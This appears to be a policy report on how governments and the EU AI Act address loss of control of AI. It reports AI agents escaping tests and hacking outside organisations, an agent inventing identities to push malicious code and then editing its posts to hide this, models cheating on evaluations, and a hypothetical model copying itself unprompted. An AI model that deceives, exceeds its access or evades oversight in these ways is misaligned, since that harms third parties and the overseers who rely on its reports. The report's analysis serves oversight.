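Governments were supporting separate scientific work while their leaders talked about growth. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out a week before the Paris summit. Some of the summit's roughly 100 side events focused on the loss of human control. CSIS thought that investors and businesses were, in effect, attending a different summit from nearly everyone else.

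Much the same thing happened in New Delhi, where Yoshua Bengio discussed the second edition of the report with officials on 20 February, the day before the Indian government announced the declaration's endorsements. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), the moderator asked him what had changed most since 2025, and he named the growing independence of AI agents, which work for hours or days with passwords and internet access. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said, and he found the way agents had begun to interact with one another "a bit concerning".

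Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control, was on the same panel. She wanted policymakers to turn scientific findings into standards and laws, but warned that badly targeted rules could give citizens a false promise of protection. She also said her government was itself experimenting with agents and considering how much freedom to give them.

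Singapore organised a conference of more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials in May 2026. The conference led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July. The listed contributors include people from the UK, Japanese and Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry and a Chinese state research academy, but nobody from the US government. All contributed as individuals, so their agreement doesn't bind the bodies they work for.

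One section deals entirely with assessing the risk of losing control and describes three ways this could happen. AI systems might actively undermine the measures meant to control them. People might deliberately release highly independent agents, some of which can already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Or AI might gradually gain economic, cultural and political influence until people no longer control their own institutions.

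Casper and Mindermann recommend separately measuring each ability that a loss of control would require. Even with such tests, they consider assessing the overall risk closer to prediction than to measurement. But they already regard behaviour that undermines control as a practical problem, because it interferes with safety testing.

Even in this document, misuse takes up more room than loss of control, which is the last of seven policy areas. The other six are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy and openly downloadable models. The experts covered the concerns that leaders preferred and kept loss of control as well.

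The UN's 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, reached a related conclusion in its first report, presented in Geneva. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling those agents lagged behind. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

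On this evidence, the subject moved from leaders' texts to experts' texts, with governments' help. The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue that the panel informs, Singapore's government organised the conference, and the UK provided the secretariat for Bengio's report. Governments would not have done this if they had wanted to forget about loss of control. Although most leaders had stopped mentioning the problem, the signatories of the Paris Call could draw on several years of work on it.

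Still, the move had a drawback, because experts can explain a danger but somebody in government has to decide how much of it to accept. The UN panel's report, like Bengio's, makes no policy recommendations, because the panel's chairs thought that these would politicise the evidence. Casper and Mindermann describe the Singapore Consensus as a scientific document, not a policy one. At Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by the Paris summit, but in July 2026 the Singapore list of research to be done still included "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control.

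## What does EU law require companies to do about loss of control?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required companies that sell the most capable AI models in the EU to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them. Companies can find practical detail in the voluntary Code of Practice, since the Act gives little. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. By early December it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from tests, but had not opened formal proceedings.

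### From systemic risk to loss of control

Article 55, which contains the main duties, covers "systemic risk" and doesn't mention loss of control. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. "Reasonably foreseeable" harm is enough, so a regulator worried about loss of control doesn't have to wait for harm to occur.

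The duties apply only to a small group of models. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies make such models.

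The number of operations used to train a model is only loosely related to whether the model would evade its operators. But a company can calculate it before training ends, and there is little room to dispute the result. The Commission has to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete.

Companies above the threshold have four duties under Article 55:

- They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
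- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the development, sale or use of the model.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act's link to loss of control is in a recital, a passage that explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it but creates no duty of its own. *Recital 110* repeats the Bletchley Declaration's wording on misuse and issues of control. It also names models that copy themselves, as the G7's Hiroshima code had done, and lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that affect risk. Loss of control therefore falls under Article 55, but as one item on a long list that includes weapons, hacking, bias and disinformation.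 If the Act had been the only guidance, a company might have covered loss of control in a paragraph.

### How the rules survived 2023

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules of this kind. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to regulate the models behind such products. France, Germany and Italy then objected in the joint paper that Kraus describes. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers.

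Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document its work and respect copyright, but only providers of models with systemic risk would have to test for dangers and reduce them. The compromise included the codes the three governments wanted, as a way for companies to show they comply with a binding law.

The threshold probably made the stricter rules easier to accept. At the time, perhaps one or two models had passed 10^25 operations, and both were American. France and Germany could therefore agree to the rules with little immediate effect on their own companies, so the rules' survival is only modest evidence that these governments were worried about the most capable models. Mistral AI has since signed the Code, though, which suggests that the rules were acceptable to at least one European developer.

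### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns Article 55 of the AI Act into detailed instructions in its chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The Code's most important addition to the Act on this subject is that a signatory must examine loss of control even if it considers the risk far-fetched.

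The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. This definition is wider than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which only covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If a company spent an afternoon unable to stop a model, that would be a loss of control under the Code's definition but usually not under the report's.

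Companies must also consider where a risk comes from. The Code sorts these sources into capabilities, propensities, and affordances (what a model can reach and use), which resemble the three conditions for loss of control in Bengio's report. The law firm BCLP cites the ability to evade human oversight as an example of a capability, and misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness" as examples of propensities. A lawless model acts without regard for legal duties that would bind a person in its position. The Code's list of propensities also includes power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, and more ordinary failings such as bias and unreliability.

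### One imaginary model, step by step

Suppose a company trains Heron, an imaginary programming model, with 5 × 10^25 operations. Heron can work alone for two days in a customer's cloud account.

Heron is over the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission. As a signatory, it also needs a framework, a document explaining how it manages systemic risk. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release, then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework divides each of the four compulsory risks into tiers. For loss of control, the company might define a tier-one model as one that can copy itself to another server only if somebody gives it the passwords. A tier-two model can find the passwords itself, and a tier-three model can also keep its copies running while people try to shut them down.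 The company has to justify these tiers, describe the safeguards each would need, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.

While Heron is still in training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as each time the computing used doubles. The full assessment comes before release and starts with identifying the risks. The company must include loss of control among them and write scenarios for it. In one scenario, Heron falls behind on a job and starts extra copies of itself in the customer's account without telling anyone.

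To analyse the risk, the company then collects outside evidence, for example from incident databases, and tests whether Heron can find passwords and whether it tends to do so unprompted. It also has to guard against Heron deliberately doing badly in the tests. In 200 trial runs, Heron might find a password on its own six times and start an unauthorised copy once. The company uses results like these to work out how the scenario could unfold and to estimate how likely and how serious it would be.

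Heron is at tier two, and the company compares this with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the framework allows tier-two models on the market only with strict limits on their permissions, the company can't release Heron yet. It might retrain Heron, cut off its access to stored passwords and set up a second system to monitor it. The company then returns to the identification step and repeats the cycle until it finds every identified risk acceptable. It reports all this to the AI Office and can release Heron.

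The company must keep monitoring Heron after release. It reviews its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. According to BCLP, the company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds a limit of 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It also points out that no obvious deadline applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but does no concrete harm. An unauthorised copy of Heron that a customer found and deleted might be such a case. This is a weakness in the rules, because harmless early failures are the most useful warnings of a later loss of control.

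The company also writes the standard by which it judges itself, so it could have set tier two so high that Heron never reached it. The Code limits this somewhat by requiring the company to give its reasons to a regulator and follow the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete. The EU would find it hard to set the tiers itself because, as the Singapore Consensus acknowledged, researchers still lack clear red lines for loss of control.

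### Who signed, and what applies to the others

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers loss of control. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

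Meta refused the Code but is still bound by Article 55. A company that follows neither the Code nor a future European standard has to show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the systemic-risk duties also cover models released openly for anyone to download. But the requirement to assess loss of control specifically is in the Code, so a company outside it could try to argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission would have to judge that argument with only the recital as a guide.

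Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance with the law, and Samwald and colleagues state that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies have more time to bring older models into line, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 for those released before August 2025, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm WSGR notes that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if the dialogues don't settle its concerns.

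The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address, and mentions recent public attention to AI "acting outside human control". When the Code came out a year earlier, the Commission also cited "loss of control over the model", as quoted by the security association ASIS International. So the Commission kept using the term publicly while most leaders' summit texts omitted it.

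The Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify the EU's digital rules, changed the timetable of the AI Act in 2026. It delayed parts of the Act other than the rules on advanced AI.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI systems, for example in hiring or critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
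| High-risk AI systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Commission's edition of the Act, which marks the Omnibus's amendments, shows none in Article 51, so the 10^25 threshold is unchanged. Most of the rules the EU postponed concern safety in the wider sense, such as unfair treatment of job applicants. But the EU also delayed by 16 months the high-risk rules' requirement for human oversight of AI systems in critical infrastructure, which matters for loss of control.

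### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission soon faced its first enforcement test, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 and hacked outside organisations. Euronews broke the news in October that the EU was investigating (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

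Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. This concerns loss of control in the strict sense, since a regulator that cared only about misuse would ask who can access a company's systems and would have less reason to ask about containing the models.

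Companies have reported incidents inconsistently. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI did file one about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, even though nobody has shown measurable harm there. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" but is vague about how serious they must be, which partly explains the inconsistency.

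On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. It replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

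### Does the law cover tests inside a company?

The Commission may lose such a case, because the agents escaped during tests and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The reporting duty applies to companies whose models are on the market, but this model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters considers this a structural flaw in the law, since the most demanding tests of a model always happen before release. Aviation accident investigators, by contrast, cover test flights as well as certified ones. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from such tests, because the public otherwise depends on companies to disclose them voluntarily.

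In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Two OpenAI models took part in the attack, and OpenAI described the one chiefly responsible as an internal research model that it never released. If the duty to report depends on whether a released model was involved, two equally dangerous escapes could have different legal consequences by chance.

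The Commission takes the widest view of when the duties on systemic risk, including loss of control, apply. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that they apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 of the Act, which covers risks from a model's development, and Recital 110, which describes risks along the whole lifecycle, support this view. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A plausible reading is that a company must manage risks while developing a model it goes on to sell, but has no such duty for a prototype it never releases.

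Two readings of the Act could narrow that gap. Apollo Research argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally, not only when customers get it. On that reading, the Act covers an unreleased model that writes a company's code every day, but may not cover one that is only undergoing tests. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an accident such as an agent's break-in at Hugging Face.

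The Commission's best argument is probably that the escapes were failures to assess risk during internal research, which Bloomberg's sources say it could claim. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, whose framework has to take account of models still in development. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies keep commitments like these. He doubts that restricting a model's sale would be enough, since a company can say it has switched to another. He suggests limiting internet access until the company fixes the problem.

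Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel sees no clear consensus among lawyers. He describes the Act as product legislation, designed around the point when a product goes on sale, which makes it a poor fit for a danger that can begin in the laboratory. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on the question.

### The pull of competitiveness

The EU has been trying to catch up in AI while writing these rules. Even the Code begins with the aims of improving the internal market and promoting AI uptake, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

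In February 2025, the day after the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its planned AI liability directive because it expected no agreement on it. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their claims in court. Kraus lists this among the retreats, but it affects loss of control only indirectly. A liability claim can be brought only after harm has occurred, and only if someone survives to sue, though the prospect of large damages would have given developers another reason to contain their models.

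Victims may still be able to use the EU's revised law on defective products. But Gori told Soares that manufacturers can defend themselves under that law by arguing that the product left their control against their will. A company that failed to contain an AI agent could therefore use the agent's escape as a defence. Gori asks whether regulators should look instead at what the company did to prevent the escape.

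In April 2025, the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which proposed up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, backed by a €20 billion fund. It also promised more data, skills and adoption, and a help desk for companies that have to comply with the AI Act. The plan left every duty on systemic risk in place, but it committed the EU to building its own frontier models. That would place more European companies under Article 55 and might revive the objections of 2023.

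The EU also faces pressure from the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most companies with duties under Article 55 are American, so any case about loss of control may also become a trade dispute.

### Is a duty to assess a risk a sign of priority?

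The EU requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control, including by looking for tendencies such as power-seeking. This requirement is hard to explain by concerns about misuse or competition. Complying with it also takes resources, and the EU kept it in an overhaul that delayed other parts of the AI Act. The EU's legal duties are therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that governments have stopped taking loss of control seriously.

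But a risk's priority depends on what a government gives up to address it, and so far the EU has given up little. The burden of these rules falls mostly on foreign companies, which decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The Omnibus may have spared the rules because European businesses were complaining about other ones. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

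In September 2026, after several AI companies' leaders had called for slower development, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. A Commission spokesperson said that week that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, but only an enforcement case can confirm this. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, which would give the Commission until about February 2027.

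## Did the UK stop working on loss of control when it renamed its institute?

The UK kept working on loss of control after its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Within a month, AISI was recruiting researchers to counter loss of control, and it has since tested models for misalignment and funded outside research on the problem. But ministers didn't mention loss of control when they announced the new name, and AISI still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing.

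### The founding purpose and the new name

The institute's original remit ranged from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) described as the most unlikely but extreme risk. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), made loss of control one of four priorities for early tests, along with misuse, harm to society and the strength of models' safeguards. The institute would check whether models could deceive their operators, replicate on their own or adapt to human attempts to intervene. It might also track whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI.

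Her Labour successor, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the UK refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The examples were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

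The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the UK's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change".

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He said other programmes in the department would deal with bias. Near the end, he cited Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He added that the UK "cannot afford to ignore" these risks. Risk from the models themselves is a fair description of misalignment, although Kyle didn't use the word.

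Kyle (2025) repeated the warning the same day in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, and argued that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test.

| Text | Bias | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, 2 November 2023 | Included | Named |
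| Founding policy paper, November 2023 | Included | Named as one of four testing priorities |
| Renaming announcement, 14 February 2025 | Excluded | Absent |
| Kyle's letter to the committee, 24 February 2025 | Left to other programmes | Described but not named |

### How observers read the change

Some saw the new name as a retreat from work on loss of control. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, an article for Fortune, Meyer (2025) concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the potential for "AI running amok". This was a reasonable inference from the announcement, which was all the government had published at that point. Meyer also thought the UK was aligning itself with the Trump administration. The UK can't have been copying the US decision to rename its own institute, which came four months later, but it may have guessed what the administration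 would welcome.

Most of the critics whom journalists quoted were worried about bias and ethics rather than loss of control. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope without a clear plan for anyone else to deal with it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

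A second reading is that the institute was narrowing its work to the most severe risks, still including loss of control. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle's letter fits this reading better than the press release does, because in it he treated dangerous models as a future security problem.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected to the new ties with defence, taking the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Such models have security weaknesses of their own, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of the UK institute investigating these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to the systems being approved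 before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

This objection also matters for loss of control, since a misaligned model could do more damage in a military system than in most other places. The government didn't help its case by announcing, on the day it renamed the institute, an agreement to explore uses of AI in public services with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

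### What AISI did next

On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after the renaming, AISI published a post about the growing gap between what AI can do and what people can do to make it safe. The post named "developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" as one of the risks. AISI was hiring for one team to counter misuse and two teams, Control and Alignment, to counter loss of control.

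In May, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed six kinds of risk. Three mainly concern misuse: hacking, dangerous science and other crime. A fourth, autonomous systems, includes AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The team working on it had written 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. It also planned to test whether models tend to preserve themselves or try to "permanently circumvent human control". Such propensity tests are good evidence of concern about misalignment.

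AISI also researches ways for companies to keep control of models that they can't be sure are aligned.

The alignment team works on the harder problem of building systems that don't attempt to cause harm. It starts from the view that nobody can reliably stop a sufficiently capable system from getting around its safeguards. Its first goal is to make AI systems honest, since a deceptive one could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. The team wants its methods to keep working for systems far more capable than people. In a separate post, AISI described the team's concern as systems that are not under human control and pursue a course of action that could lead to "egregious harm". That is close to Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control.

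The agenda also shows that Meyer went too far in reporting that the institute was no longer looking at risks to society. The other two kinds of risk the agenda lists are the effects of widespread AI use on institutions and the influence of AI on people, including manipulation and emotional dependence. AISI also kept studying misinformation, which had been in its founding remit. In September 2025, seven months after the renaming, it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters.

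AISI's publications don't make clear how it divides its effort. AISI withholds the details of its work on dangerous science and says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. Research on alignment is easier to publish than research on weapons, so loss of control is probably a smaller share of AISI's work than the public record suggests.

### Findings on autonomy and oversight

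In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests. The best models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The report covered models released up to October 2025, so these figures are now out of date. In May 2026, AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up.

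AISI tests how models tend to behave as well as what they are able to do. In November 2025 it published the results of misalignment tests on three Claude models, one of them unreleased at the time of testing. In April 2026 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

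AISI has also studied whether people will still be able to detect such behaviour in future. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, and considered how it might become harder, as models improve, to audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate when something goes wrong. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, researchers put an AI agent in an isolated test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a model can discover that a government is testing it, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

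Early in 2026, a year after the renaming, AISI advertised jobs in a new team on loss of control. The team would study how people could lose the ability to oversee, correct or shut down AI systems. AISI said accounts of how this might happen were far less developed than those for hacking or for chemical and biological risks, which is why it was adding staff.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest public commitment to the problem is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the UK government launched in summer 2025 with AISI's Canadian counterpart, Amazon, Anthropic and others. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the fund supports work on the risks from misaligned systems. Projects can try to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or to design systems that don't attempt them.

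The first grants came in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers could also receive computing time and advice from AISI's scientists.

Concern about misuse would hardly explain such a fund, but not all of the £27 million is public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, several philanthropic organisations and an Australian government department. Khlaaf's point about independence applies here too, since AISI tests some of these funders' models, though the conflict would be more serious if the companies were paying for the tests.

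Ministers presented the project partly as a way to speed up the use of AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called a lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said alignment research "tackles this head-on". The G7 and the New Delhi summit made the same argument for safety, but the UK government and its partners had backed it with funding for work on misalignment.

The project's future is less certain. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said another such programme was unlikely in 2026, but promised other academic grants. These may be just as useful, but they might not be for alignment, and the government has no legal obligation to continue the fund.

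### An incident in AISI's own tests

In July 2026 AISI came across misaligned behaviour while testing for misuse. Its researchers had run a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times in a simulated network, using seven models. They allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, and switched off some of the developers' filters to see the models' full capabilities.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several identities and using them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused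 the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

AISI had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly outside a simulation without specific prompting. The agent found deception on its own as one way to reach its goal. Some tasks were misconfigured, which led the agent to believe wrongly that they had no legitimate solution, but it sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task legitimately. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real, and warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions.

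The agents never broke out of their test environment, and AISI stopped everything within about an hour of discovering the problem, so this was not a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. But the behaviour had begun three days before AISI discovered it. AISI admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. Less careful organisations could miss such behaviour for much longer than a government institute that specialises in these risks.

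AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and restricted internet access. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and a list of the technical practices it considered most urgent for AI companies. Three days after the Mythos analysis, it published two studies on biological AI tools, so the incident hadn't stopped its work on misuse.

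### Growth, and the promised law

Elsewhere in the UK government, economic growth has had a much higher priority. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, contains 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. They include a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity by 2030 and special zones where companies can build data centres faster. He also recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the safety institute. Kyle argued in the written statement on the renaming that none of the plan's benefits were possible unless the UK could reduce the risks.

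The Conservative government had defended safety work the same way before 2025, arguing in the institute's founding paper that safer AI would lead to more adoption. Growth and safety have therefore been compatible in decisions about funding research, but harder to combine in decisions about passing laws that companies might dislike.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, repeated the aim but didn't include a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that this would have to wait for the next session.

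Parliamentarians have pressed the government to keep its promise. By December 2025, more than 100 from several parties had backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The campaign is mainly about superintelligent AI that people could not control, so support for it is a better sign of concern about loss of control than support for AI regulation in general. But these supporters are a small minority of the two Houses, and politicians risk very little by backing a campaign.

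The pressure grew after the incidents of summer 2026. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described calls for regulation as growing louder and the institute as "treading a delicate path". Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, reported that Narayan wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. In November the UK signed the Paris Declaration, which names loss of control, and the prime minister's office published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). By then, ministers were paying more public attention to the behaviour of AI systems themselves than Kyle had in Munich.

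AISI still relies on the goodwill of AI companies, rather than legal powers, to see models before their release. Its founding paper stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but they think this voluntary arrangement has been under threat.

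AISI has some of the best evidence any government holds on how models misbehave, but if a company stopped sharing its models before release, AISI could not compel it to start again. The EU is in nearly the opposite position, since it can order a company to reduce a risk but is short of technical staff.

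## How has the White House weighed the three concerns?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, named evasion of human control as a danger of powerful AI models, alongside weapons and hacking. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Since then, the White House has put competition first and misuse second. It has also asked for AI that people can control, but mainly so that soldiers and officials can depend on the systems they use.

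### Biden's reporting duty

The order's strongest measure relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president call on industry for national defence. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report regularly to the Commerce Department on their training plans, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of adversarial "red-team" tests.

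The duty initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so it probably applied to no model on the market at the time. This threshold was ten times the one the EU later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

A model met the order's definition if it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples, which NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reproduces. A model might help non-experts make CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two are misuse, but a model that deceives the people overseeing it could be misaligned. A company couldn't avoid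 reporting a model by training it to refuse customers' dangerous requests, because models with such safeguards still met the definition.

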